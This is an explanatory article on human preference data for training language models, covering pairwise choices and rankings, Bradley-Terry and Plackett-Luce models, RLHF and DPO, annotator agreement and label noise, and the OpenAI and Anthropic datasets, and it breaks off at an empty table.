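# Learning from human preference data: rankings, votes, pairwise comparisons and the quality they need

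## What a preference dataset is and how a model learns from it

A preference dataset is a collection of human judgements about which of several answers to the same request is better. Developers use these datasets to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model first learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text, and then usually learns from sample conversations to reply like an assistant. Both stages teach by example, but an example doesn't show how a good answer differs from a slightly worse one. Preference data supplies that comparison. The people who judge the answers are called annotators. They include paid workers, volunteers who vote between anonymous chatbots, forum readers who upvote a reply and users who click a thumb beneath an answer. They work under very different conditions, and the model learns their errors along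 with their preferences.

The usual unit of the data is the preference pair: a prompt with two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show one drawn at random from a set of human judgements they collected:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt | "What do people mean when they talk about the 'nuclear family'?" |
| Chosen | Defines it as a married couple and their dependent children, and traces the term to the structure of the atom |
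| Rejected | Begins "Oh that's a broad topic!" and then describes a mother, a father and children |

The record leaves out the annotator's reasons, and "chosen" does not mean correct. The chosen answer here contains a doubtful etymology, since "nuclear" in this phrase probably comes from the general sense of nucleus as a core. The record would be the same whether the annotator missed this or noticed it and did not mind. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen. Both answers may be right, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the contrast.

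### Why annotators compare

In the earlier stage, developers train the model to copy good answers that people have written, but that method is limited by what the writers can do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots whose bodies no person could steer by hand, on tasks for which nobody had a usable formula for success. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors took three to five seconds per pair, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to train a backflip, which none of them could have demonstrated. Lambert makes the same argument for text, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

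Annotators could also give each answer a score, but people use scales differently. One person's 4 is another's 3, so an average score reflects the scorers' habits as well as the quality of the answers. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this by having the same 15 experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings on the same criteria, using both scores and comparisons. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons (0.795 on Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect agreement) than from scores (0.697). The comparisons used about twelve times as many judgements, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the counts. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) likewise found comparison faster and more consistent than scoring, with eight participants.

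Choosing between two outputs is sometimes only slightly more reliable than judging them one at a time. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the same texts under three procedures, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German when the translators marked errors in one translation at a time. It was 0.24 for both when they only chose the better of two translations, which is the procedure closest to most preference data. It rose more, to 0.25 and 0.36, when they saw two translations together and marked every error.

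Comparisons also don't record how good the answers are, so a choice between two excellent answers looks the same in the data as a choice between two poor ones. Zhao and colleagues needed the experts' scores to place the paintings on a common scale. Scores and choices also don't measure quite the same thing. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for the same answers and found that they disagreed on nearly 60% of 500 human comparisons. Ties account for much of the disagreement. Both methods produced a winner in about 41% of the comparisons, and the winners differed in a third of those. The answers in the conflicting cases tended to be close in quality, and annotators seem to have paid attention to different aspects of the answers depending on whether they were scoring or choosing.

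Most preference data takes one of four forms. A pairwise choice names the better of two answers, often on a graded scale of five or eight points. Developers commonly reduce the grade to a plain win before training, which discards preference strength (how much better the annotator judged the chosen answer to be). A ranking puts three or more answers in order, and a ranking of four answers contains six pairs. Some authors, including Bansal and colleagues, also call a choice between two answers a ranking. A rating gives one answer a number, and developers can build pairs by matching a higher-rated answer with a lower-rated one. A thumbs-up is a single bit about a single answer. The user who clicks it has usually seen no alternative, so it does not directly yield a pair, and training on it requires other methods or an assumption about what the user would have rejected.

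### From choices to scores

A set of pairs holds only wins and losses, whereas training needs a way to evaluate answers that no annotator has seen. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

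P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and rises towards 100% as the gap between them widens. The Elo system for rating chess players uses the same idea.

Developers estimate the scores with a reward model. In the most common design, which Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies his textbook, sets out in code, this is a language model with one extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Training adjusts the reward model so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each pair it computes a loss,

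loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected),

and changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss over the dataset.

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the formula gives a 69% chance that an annotator would prefer the chosen answer, and the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the loss would have been −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore changes them more than one that confirms them, which is useful if the scores are wrong but harmful if the label is wrong.

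Because only differences enter the formula, scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, even if the constant differs between prompts. So a score of 3 for an answer about tax law and a score of 1 for a poem do not show that the tax answer is better. The loss has no natural way to handle ties. Bansal and colleagues dropped them before training, while Christiano and colleagues counted each as half a win for each side.

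There are good reasons to doubt that each answer has one stable score. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, notes that people's preferences drift over time, depend on how the choice is framed, and can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences. Whitfill and Slocum object that a large gap in scores means only that people reliably choose one answer over the other, which is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley-Terry gives both improvements the same gap in scores. Most datasets also contain only one judgement per pair, so they don't show how often people would choose each answer, and the reward model has to estimate this from similar pairs.

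### How RLHF and DPO use the pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs only to fit the reward model. The language model then writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without a constraint, this process would move the language model towards kinds of text that the preference data never covered, where the reward model's scores mean little. The training objective is therefore the average score minus β times a measure of how far the language model has moved from a reference model, normally a copy from before this stage. A large β keeps the two models close together. Even so, the reward model scores many answers that no annotator saw, and training makes any feature that it overvalues more common.

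*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, each answer's probability is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for the score gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so this term cancels, and the log-ratios, multiplied by β, can replace the scores in the loss above. With β at 0.1, for instance, the gap of 0.8 from the worked example arises once training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 8 more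 than that of the rejected one. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the strongest updates where the model's implied scores put the pair in the wrong order. The derivation also applies to full rankings through the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers.

### What an agreement rate reveals

Developers rarely have an answer key to check their annotators against, but they can measure the agreement rate, which is the share of comparisons on which two annotators choose the same answer. Two people clicking at random would agree half the time, so a rate of 50% is no better than chance.

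Turning agreement into accuracy takes two assumptions: that every pair has one right answer, and that the two annotators err independently, each being right with probability p. They agree if both are right, which happens with probability p², or if both are wrong, which happens with probability (1−p)². There is only one way to be wrong when there are two options. The agreement rate is therefore

p² + (1−p)².

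Setting this equal to 73% gives a p of about 84%. Disagreement on 27% of the pairs would then correspond to an error rate of only 16% for each annotator. (The equation has a second solution, in which each annotator is right 16% of the time. Agreement alone cannot rule that out.)

A model can match annotators' labels more often than the annotators match each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons, each labelled by three experts. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper mistakenly treats that number as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of a model trained on the labels. On the two assumptions above, 71.4% agreement implies that each expert is right about 83% of the time, so a judge who was always right would match a single expert on 83% of the pairs and the majority of three on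 92%. Even if there are no right answers, a model that always picked the answer most people favour would match a randomly chosen annotator at least as often as two annotators match each other.

Both assumptions often fail. Many pairs have no right answer because people's tastes differ. In the same 5,651 comparisons, agreement corrected for chance was 0.50 on questions of law and regulation and 0.35 on the arts. If 84% of people preferred one answer in every pair and 16% sincerely preferred the other, two people picked at random would agree 73% of the time, even though nobody had made a mistake. Fallible annotators with a common goal can agree at the same rate, but the two situations call for quite different treatment.

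Annotators' errors are not independent when they share a weakness. If a confident but false answer fools every annotator on a fifth of the pairs, those pairs contribute 20 percentage points of agreement, all of it wrong. To reach 73% agreement overall, annotators then need to agree on only 66% of the remaining pairs, which they would do if each were right on 79% of them. They would be right on only 63% of the whole dataset, but would agree as often as annotators with independent errors who are right 84% of the time.

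Published agreement rates also depend on the rules of the task. Bansal and colleagues report 62.7% agreement between people, but their annotators could declare a tie, and when one annotator declared a tie and the other made a definite choice, that counted as half an agreement. The formula does not apply to rates calculated this way.

### Random and systematic error

How much damage wrong labels do depends on whether they follow a pattern. Random error consists of wrong labels that fall on either answer without one, as when an annotator misclicks or loses concentration. Let P be the probability that an annotator truly prefers A to B, and let e be the share of labels that flip at random. The dataset can show A as the winner in two ways. Either the annotator preferred A and the label did not flip, with probability (1−e)P, or the annotator preferred B and the label did flip, with probability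 e(1−P). The sum is

e + (1−2e)P.

With e at 20%, a preference of 90% becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 74%. The distance from an even split shrinks from 40 points to 24, but A stays ahead for any e below one half. At one half, every pair is split evenly and no learning is possible, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that the optimum of the DPO loss under random flips reproduces the shrunken probability, not the true one. In Bradley-Terry scores, the gap in the example falls from 2.2 to just over 1, so the model learns the right ordering but with too little confidence.

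Christiano and colleagues had built a mild version of this into their reward model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers will be right by chance, so this amounts to an e of 5%.

Someone who knew the flip rate e could undo the shrinkage by subtracting e from the recorded share and dividing by 1−2e, which turns 74% back into 90% when e is 20%. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds a similar correction into the DPO loss. At that flip rate, estimating the 90% with the same precision takes about six times as many comparisons as it would with clean labels. The flip rate is also rarely known. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, while Liang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found 20% to 40%. Part of the difference may come from how noise is defined, since a figure based on disagreement will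 include differences of taste.

Finding the individual labels that were flipped is even harder. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how well someone who knows the true scores could tell from one annotation whether it was flipped. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess is wrong 31% of the time for a pair whose scores differ by 0.8. This is because even without flips, annotators would choose the lower-scoring answer in such a pair 31% of the time, so a surprising label is weak evidence of an error.

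The ordering can survive even when flip rates differ between pairs. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates errors that become more common as the options get closer, which is surely nearer to how people behave. Each pair then has its own flip rate e, and its order holds as long as e is below one half and flips are equally likely in either direction.

Systematic error breaks that last condition because its wrong labels favour a recurring feature of the answers, such as length or flattery. Suppose that answer A is better than B but shorter, and that 60% of annotators would prefer A on reflection. If one in five of these annotators chooses B because it is longer, and nobody errs in the opposite direction, A wins only 0.8 × 60%, or 48% of the time. The order has reversed, although only 12% of the labels are wrong. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels would have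 left A ahead with 56%. The same bias would reduce a 90% preference only to 72%, so the reversals concentrate among the close pairs.

This kind of error also affects more than the pairs that contain it. Random flips tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a bias towards long answers pushes in the same direction each time, so the reward model learns to treat length as part of quality. With the earlier scores, a length bonus of 1.0 raises the answer at 0.4 to 1.4, above the better answer at 1.2. RLHF then makes long answers more common on all kinds of prompts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tries to counter this by estimating a separate flip probability for each pair from features that include the lengths of the answers, but someone must already have suspected that length was a problem. Lambert considers wordiness and formatting habits comparatively easy to detect, and flattery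 harder, because it reflects human tendencies that annotator instructions seldom mention.

Collecting more judgements per pair reduces random error but does not correct a shared bias. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. In the example with the misleading length, where each annotator picks the better answer 48% of the time, a majority of three picks it 47% of the time.

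## Ranking several answers at once: OpenAI's summarisation and InstructGPT data

OpenAI ran into a shared bias of this kind in 2019, when its researchers used annotators' choices to train a model to summarise text. The annotators liked summaries that copied sentences from the original, so the model learned to copy. The results were good by the annotators' standard, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. OpenAI supervised its annotators much more closely for its next dataset, in 2020, and extended the method from summaries to requests of all kinds in 2022. The GPT-3 models it trained on the 2020 and 2022 datasets are long out of date, but later work on ranked data still takes OpenAI's procedures as its starting point.

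### Pairs of summaries, 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each comparison covered only two summaries, so the dataset contains no rankings of three or more. In about 44% of the comparisons, the post's author had written one of the summaries. Models at various stages of training wrote the rest. To limit the influence of length, the researchers kept only posts whose authors had summarised them in 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words).

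Before hiring a larger team, the researchers made many comparisons themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few annotators and then wrote the instructions. These listed six qualities roughly in order of importance, from whether the summary captures the essence of the post to its style. The annotators came from the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than per comparison. After paid training, it kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

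Annotators first wrote down what they took each summary to mean without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Confidence is slightly different from preference strength, and the reward model learned only from which summary they chose. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to find and discuss disagreements. They also dismissed the weakest performers.

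Annotators agreed with each other on 72% of the comparisons in the training data. On a subset that researchers also judged, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). When researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Much of the original disagreement therefore probably came from oversights or unclear criteria rather than lasting differences of taste, although some researchers may have simply given in during discussion.

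Taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone's errors had been independent, the formula from the previous section would predict about 79%, and the difference is well within the margins of error. OpenAI still collected only one judgement for most comparisons, because it wanted as many comparisons as possible. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model did better with them than without them. Leaving out the annotators with poor agreement rates did not help. We would expect both results if most of the errors were random, since labels with random errors still favour the better summary on average.

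Training on the comparisons had a large effect on the summaries. Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. The models trained on comparisons also wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their share of wins by about five points, but the largest model still won about 65% of the time.

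### Rankings of four to nine answers, 2022

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to general requests and called the resulting models InstructGPT. To collect comparisons faster, they showed annotators four to nine answers to each prompt and asked for a ranking. The reward model's training data covered 33,207 prompts. Customers had typed 26,584 of these into a test page for earlier versions of the model, and annotators had written the other 6,623. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information, and accepted at most 200 prompts per user. Over 96% of the data was in English.

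OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale, using a screening test to choose them. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, looking for roughly 75% agreement, and graded the written replies, looking for roughly 6 out of 7. They also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

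OpenAI told the annotators producing the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation of the models, it reversed this order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what it really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from rankings based on different priorities from those used in the final evaluation.

For each prompt, an annotator first rated every answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The annotator then ranked the answers. The instructions encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but OpenAI dropped the ties for training.

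The annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired without the screening test to see whether the results would carry over to other people, agreed 77.3% of the time. The higher figure doesn't show that the unscreened annotators were better judges, since a group can also agree more because its members share a habit. In a more informative check, OpenAI split the training annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to other people recruited in the same way.

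Annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This shows the value of human feedback, but not of rankings in particular, because OpenAI did not train a comparable model on separately collected pairs.

### From one ranking to many pairs

A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The InstructGPT rankings therefore contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on these pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

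The pairs from one ranking are not independent observations, because ranking A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Four answers make six pairs, and six separate choices could come out in 64 ways, but the four answers have only 24 possible orders. All the pairs also come from one person at one sitting. If that person misreads the best of nine answers and puts it last, eight pairs are wrong.

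How much information is lost depends on the scores, but it is easy to calculate when all the answers are equally good. In that case, if annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model, which the next part explains, the 6 pairs from a ranking of four answers determine the scores about as precisely as 3.6 independent comparisons. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine are equivalent to about 11. Ranking can still save work, because an annotator reads only nine answers to rank them, compared with 22 for 11 separate comparisons. However, people can only keep so many answers in mind, and one recommendation from research on human judgement is to compare no more than seven options at a time.

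The dependence between pairs also caused overfitting. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model fitted the training labels so closely within a single pass that it got worse at predicting new ones. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass can adjust the model to the same answer eight times. The model was very sensitive to such repetition, and also overfitted when it went through the whole dataset more than once.

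The solution was to treat all the pairs from a prompt as one element of a batch, the group of examples that training processes before each update. Every answer then contributes to only one update per pass, and the reward model scores it once instead of once per pair. The loss is averaged over the prompt's pairs, so a ranking of nine answers does not count six times as much as a ranking of four. A batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. This change stopped the overfitting, and the reward model predicted new comparisons much better.

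### The probability of a whole ranking

Keeping the pairs together changes when the model learns from them, but the loss still multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent. The Plackett-Luce model avoids this by giving the whole ranking a probability. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step the chance of picking an answer is proportional to exp(score). If the scores from first place to last are s1, s2, …, sK, then

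P(ranking) = exp(s1) / [exp(s1) + … + exp(sK)] × exp(s2) / [exp(s2) + … + exp(sK)] × … × exp(sK−1) / [exp(sK−1) + exp(sK)].

With two answers, only one factor remains, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Suppose that answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. A comes first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665, and B then beats C with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.731. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.486. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives 0.731 for A over B, 0.731 for B over C and 0.881 for A over C, and their product is 0.471. The same calculation for all six rankings gives:

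| Ranking | Plackett-Luce | Product of the three pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.009 |

The Plackett-Luce probabilities add up to 1, but the products add up to only about 0.87. The missing 0.13 is the probability that the three independent choices form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. No ranking can express a cycle, so the products are not a probability distribution over rankings. Dividing every product by 0.87 would make the total 1, but it would also raise the probability of the ranking A, B, C to 0.54, further from the Plackett-Luce value than before.

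The probability for each pair on its own is still correct. A ranks above B in three of the rankings, and the Plackett-Luce probabilities of those three rankings add up to 0.731, which is exactly the Bradley-Terry value. Splitting rankings into pairs therefore gives the correct scores with enough data, but uses each ranking less efficiently.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that estimates from whole rankings and from split pairs both converge on the true scores, with errors roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rankings. It also proves that the estimate from whole rankings has the smaller variance in large samples. Simulations in the paper, with 10 to 500 rankings, showed the same advantage, which was larger for rankings of nine answers than for rankings of four. In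 the simple case where the answers are equally good, a developer who splits the rankings needs only about 6% more of them with four answers each, or 14% more with nine, to reach the same precision.

The proof assumes that annotators follow Plackett-Luce and that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, whereas OpenAI's reward model could adjust the features as well. More efficient estimates don't help with answers that the data hardly cover, since such an answer can get the highest score by luck. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible answers in which always choosing the one with the highest estimated score does much worse on average than the best choice, however much data there is. Their remedy is to lower each answer's score in proportion to its uncertainty. The penalty in RLHF for moving away from the reference model works similarly, and their analysis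 gives a theoretical reason for it.

### Rankings against ratings

InstructGPT's annotators produced ratings as well as rankings, but the reward model learned only from the rankings. Bansal and colleagues found that scores and choices are inconsistent on about 60% of comparisons, but most of those cases involve a tie in one of the formats, so the decision to use only rankings may matter less than that figure suggests. Scores led to more ties than choices did (41% against 31%), since two answers can easily both get a 6.

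The 60% also needs a baseline, because two people who use the same format disagree too. Bansal and colleagues report 62.7% agreement between people, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. By the same rule, scores and choices agree 63% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 62.7% compares one annotator with the majority of three others. But they suggest that changing the format adds little to the disagreement already there.

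The format mattered more when people evaluated trained models. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, both score and compare answers, and trained one reward model on each kind of label. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from a small language model, and people compared the picks with answers from another OpenAI model. Random answers from the small model won 33.9% of the time, picks by the reward model trained on scores won 39.2%, and picks by the one trained on comparisons won 45.1%. When people scored the answers instead of comparing them, the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared, and both reward models gained only four or five points over random answers. A developer who tests models with comparisons may therefore overestimate the value of comparisons as training data.

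### What ranked-data methods gain over pairs

If splitting wastes so little information, training on whole rankings should help only a little. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, tested this by comparing ordinary DPO with a version that uses the Plackett-Luce formula. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, had five language models answer each one, and ranked the answers with a reward model. They then measured how well each trained model's probabilities for the answers reproduced the ranking, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

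With the same number of training steps, the Plackett-Luce version raised the correlation from 0.100 to 0.113 on one model, from 0.042 to 0.047 on a second and from 0.448 to 0.453 on a third. These gains are small, and part of them may come from how the training steps were counted. Each ranking of five answers expands into ten pairs, so if every pair counts as a separate example, DPO trains on fewer rankings in the same number of steps.

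Haldar and colleagues got much larger gains with their method, f-RPO. It treats the high-ranked and low-ranked answers as samples from two distributions and trains the model to tell them apart, with more weight on answers that are far apart in the ranking. One version reached correlations of 0.149, 0.129 and 0.486 on the same three models. But f-RPO both uses whole rankings and replaces the DPO loss, and this comparison did not include f-RPO trained on pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the rankings. The correlation also rose when they ranked more answers per prompt, though that gives the model more data.

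The same version of f-RPO improved the text that the models wrote. On 805 test instructions, a GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the untrained model between 55% and 95% of the time, depending on the model. For the Plackett-Luce version of DPO, the range was 49% to 69%. The test did not include ordinary DPO, so it compares ranked methods only with each other. The rankings were also much cleaner than human ones, because they came from a single reward model and the researchers discarded rankings in which answers had similar scores. It is not yet known whether the gains would persist with rankings that contain human annotators' errors.

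Rankings have a clearer advantage when annotators fall into groups with different tastes. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, shows that Plackett-Luce has the same mathematical form as a model that medical statisticians use for survival times, and warns that it will probably misjudge preferences on polarising subjects. Suppose that half of the annotators put answer A first and the other half put it last, while everyone finds B and C equally acceptable. Every pair then splits evenly, so all three answers get the same score, and Plackett-Luce predicts that A will come second a third of the time, when in fact it never does. Full rankings would reveal this mistake immediately, but separate pairs would not, because they would look the same if the three answers were equally good.

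Longer rankings may be necessary to identify such groups. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, consider annotators who belong to k groups, each with its own Plackett-Luce scores. Adapting an earlier theorem, they show that rankings of 2k−1 or fewer answers are not enough to determine the groups in general. Two groups therefore require rankings of at least four answers, and three groups at least six. For example, if half of the annotators rank four answers A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C, but each annotator sees only three of the answers, the data will look the same as if the halves ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. In a test on artificial data, a small model trained on pairs did no better than chance at sorting rankings into three or four groups, and longer rankings solved the problem. InstructGPT's rankings were long enough to reveal two groups, but its reward model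 could not represent them because it gave each answer a single score.

Since most datasets have shorter rankings, Li and colleagues lengthen them artificially. They generate extra answers with an untrained base model and place them, unordered, below the answers that annotators ranked. They then alternate between assigning rankings to groups and updating each group's scores. On UltraFeedback and on PERSONA, a dataset with different groups of annotators, the method improved grouping accuracy by 43.7% on average and the accuracy of predicted rankings by 15.2%. The baselines were a single Plackett-Luce model and a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, so these figures combine the benefits of modelling groups and using longer rankings. The 4.6% gain from making the rankings three times as long is a better guide to the benefit of longer rankings.

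The added answers also introduce some errors. In a check with trained ranking models, over 81% of them scored below the existing answers, but up to 19% probably deserved a higher place. These errors are systematic because they all count against the base model's better answers. Recording who made each judgement may be safer than adding answers. The theorem applies to rankings by unknown annotators. If a dataset identifies its annotators, researchers can combine many pairs from the same person, which could reveal the groups without longer rankings.

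## Choosing between two answers in a conversation: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data

OpenAI selected annotators who agreed with its researchers and gave them detailed criteria. Anthropic, which develops Claude, did neither for the dataset it published in 2022. It let people chat freely with its models, choose between two answers as they went along, and decide largely for themselves what made one better. The dataset is usually called HH-RLHF, for "helpful and harmless". *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) counted over 1,000 papers that had cited it and more than 200 models trained on it. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still calls it a standard benchmark. Several groups have checked its labels and disagreed with between a quarter and well over a third of them.

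### A choice at every turn

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an annotator typed a message to a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and saw two possible answers, from the same model or from different ones. The annotator marked a preference on a scale that, as Lambert notes, had eight points and so no midpoint for a tie. The conversation then continued from the selected answer. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

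Annotators did two separate tasks. For the helpfulness data, they asked for advice or help with any text-only task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. The harmlessness labels are reversed for training, so that the less harmful answer counts as "chosen". During collection, however, each conversation continued from the answer the annotator had picked, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve and harmlessness conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues continued from the more harmful answers to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but they came to believe that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to continue from the better answer.

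The helpfulness and harmlessness tasks conflict. Reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, but models trained on a mixture could learn both.

Anthropic gave annotators little instruction. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" and warned them that the model made up websites, but did not expect them to check many facts. Annotators often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. This error is systematic because it rewards answers for appearing to have evidence.

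Most of the annotators were US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the rest came from Upwork. When Anthropic decided whom to keep, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. It judged annotators by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that people who write well also judge answers well. When annotators later reviewed each other's comparisons, their performance as reviewers did not match Anthropic's view of their conversations, which casts some doubt on this theory. Agreement scores were also flawed, because annotators who raised difficult topics got lower ones.

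Before training, Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the annotator had expressed the weakest possible preference. They treated all the others as plain wins of equal weight. They collected the data in three batches:

| Batch | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | An early assistant model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
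| Rejection sampling | The same model, with a reward model picking the best of several answers, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A series of RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

These add up to about 162,000 comparisons, close to the roughly 160,000 that *Decoding Alignment* (2025) gives for the published data. The later batches kept the helpfulness data close to on-policy as the models improved, and added more of the high-quality answers that the first batch lacked. But nearly all the harmlessness data shows the behaviour of the earliest model.

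Bai and colleagues measured the quality of the labels only in retrospect. On about 320 comparisons, the researchers agreed with the annotators 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarisation project. If researchers and annotators were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each group would be wrong on about 25% of the pairs. If the researchers were always right, the annotators would be wrong on 37%. Both calculations assume that every pair has a correct choice, which is less plausible for open conversation than for summaries. The sample may also have been unusually hard, because the reward model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set. The largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the annotators' did, as we would expect if some of the annotators' errors were random and cancelled out in training.

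### Six sources of unreliable labels

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 80 comparisons at random from each half of the dataset and had three members of their lab relabel them to find out where the disagreement comes from. The lab members also used their own judgement of what was better, but they had two more options, which were to mark both answers as good or both as bad.

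The lab members, by majority vote, preferred the rejected answer in 25% of the comparisons and called both answers bad in another 25%, so they upheld the original label in at most half of the cases. With only 160 comparisons, these figures have a margin of error of about seven points. Harmlessness conversations made up half of the sample but only about 27% of the dataset, so the share of pairs with two bad answers is probably lower overall. The lab members also disagreed among themselves, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.46.

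Yeh and colleagues then read the disputed comparisons and the lab members' notes, and sorted the reasons into six groups. The table gives an example of each group, its share of the disputed cases on which the lab members tended to disagree, and its share of those in which they agreed that both answers were bad.

| Source of unreliability | Example | Low agreement | Both bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
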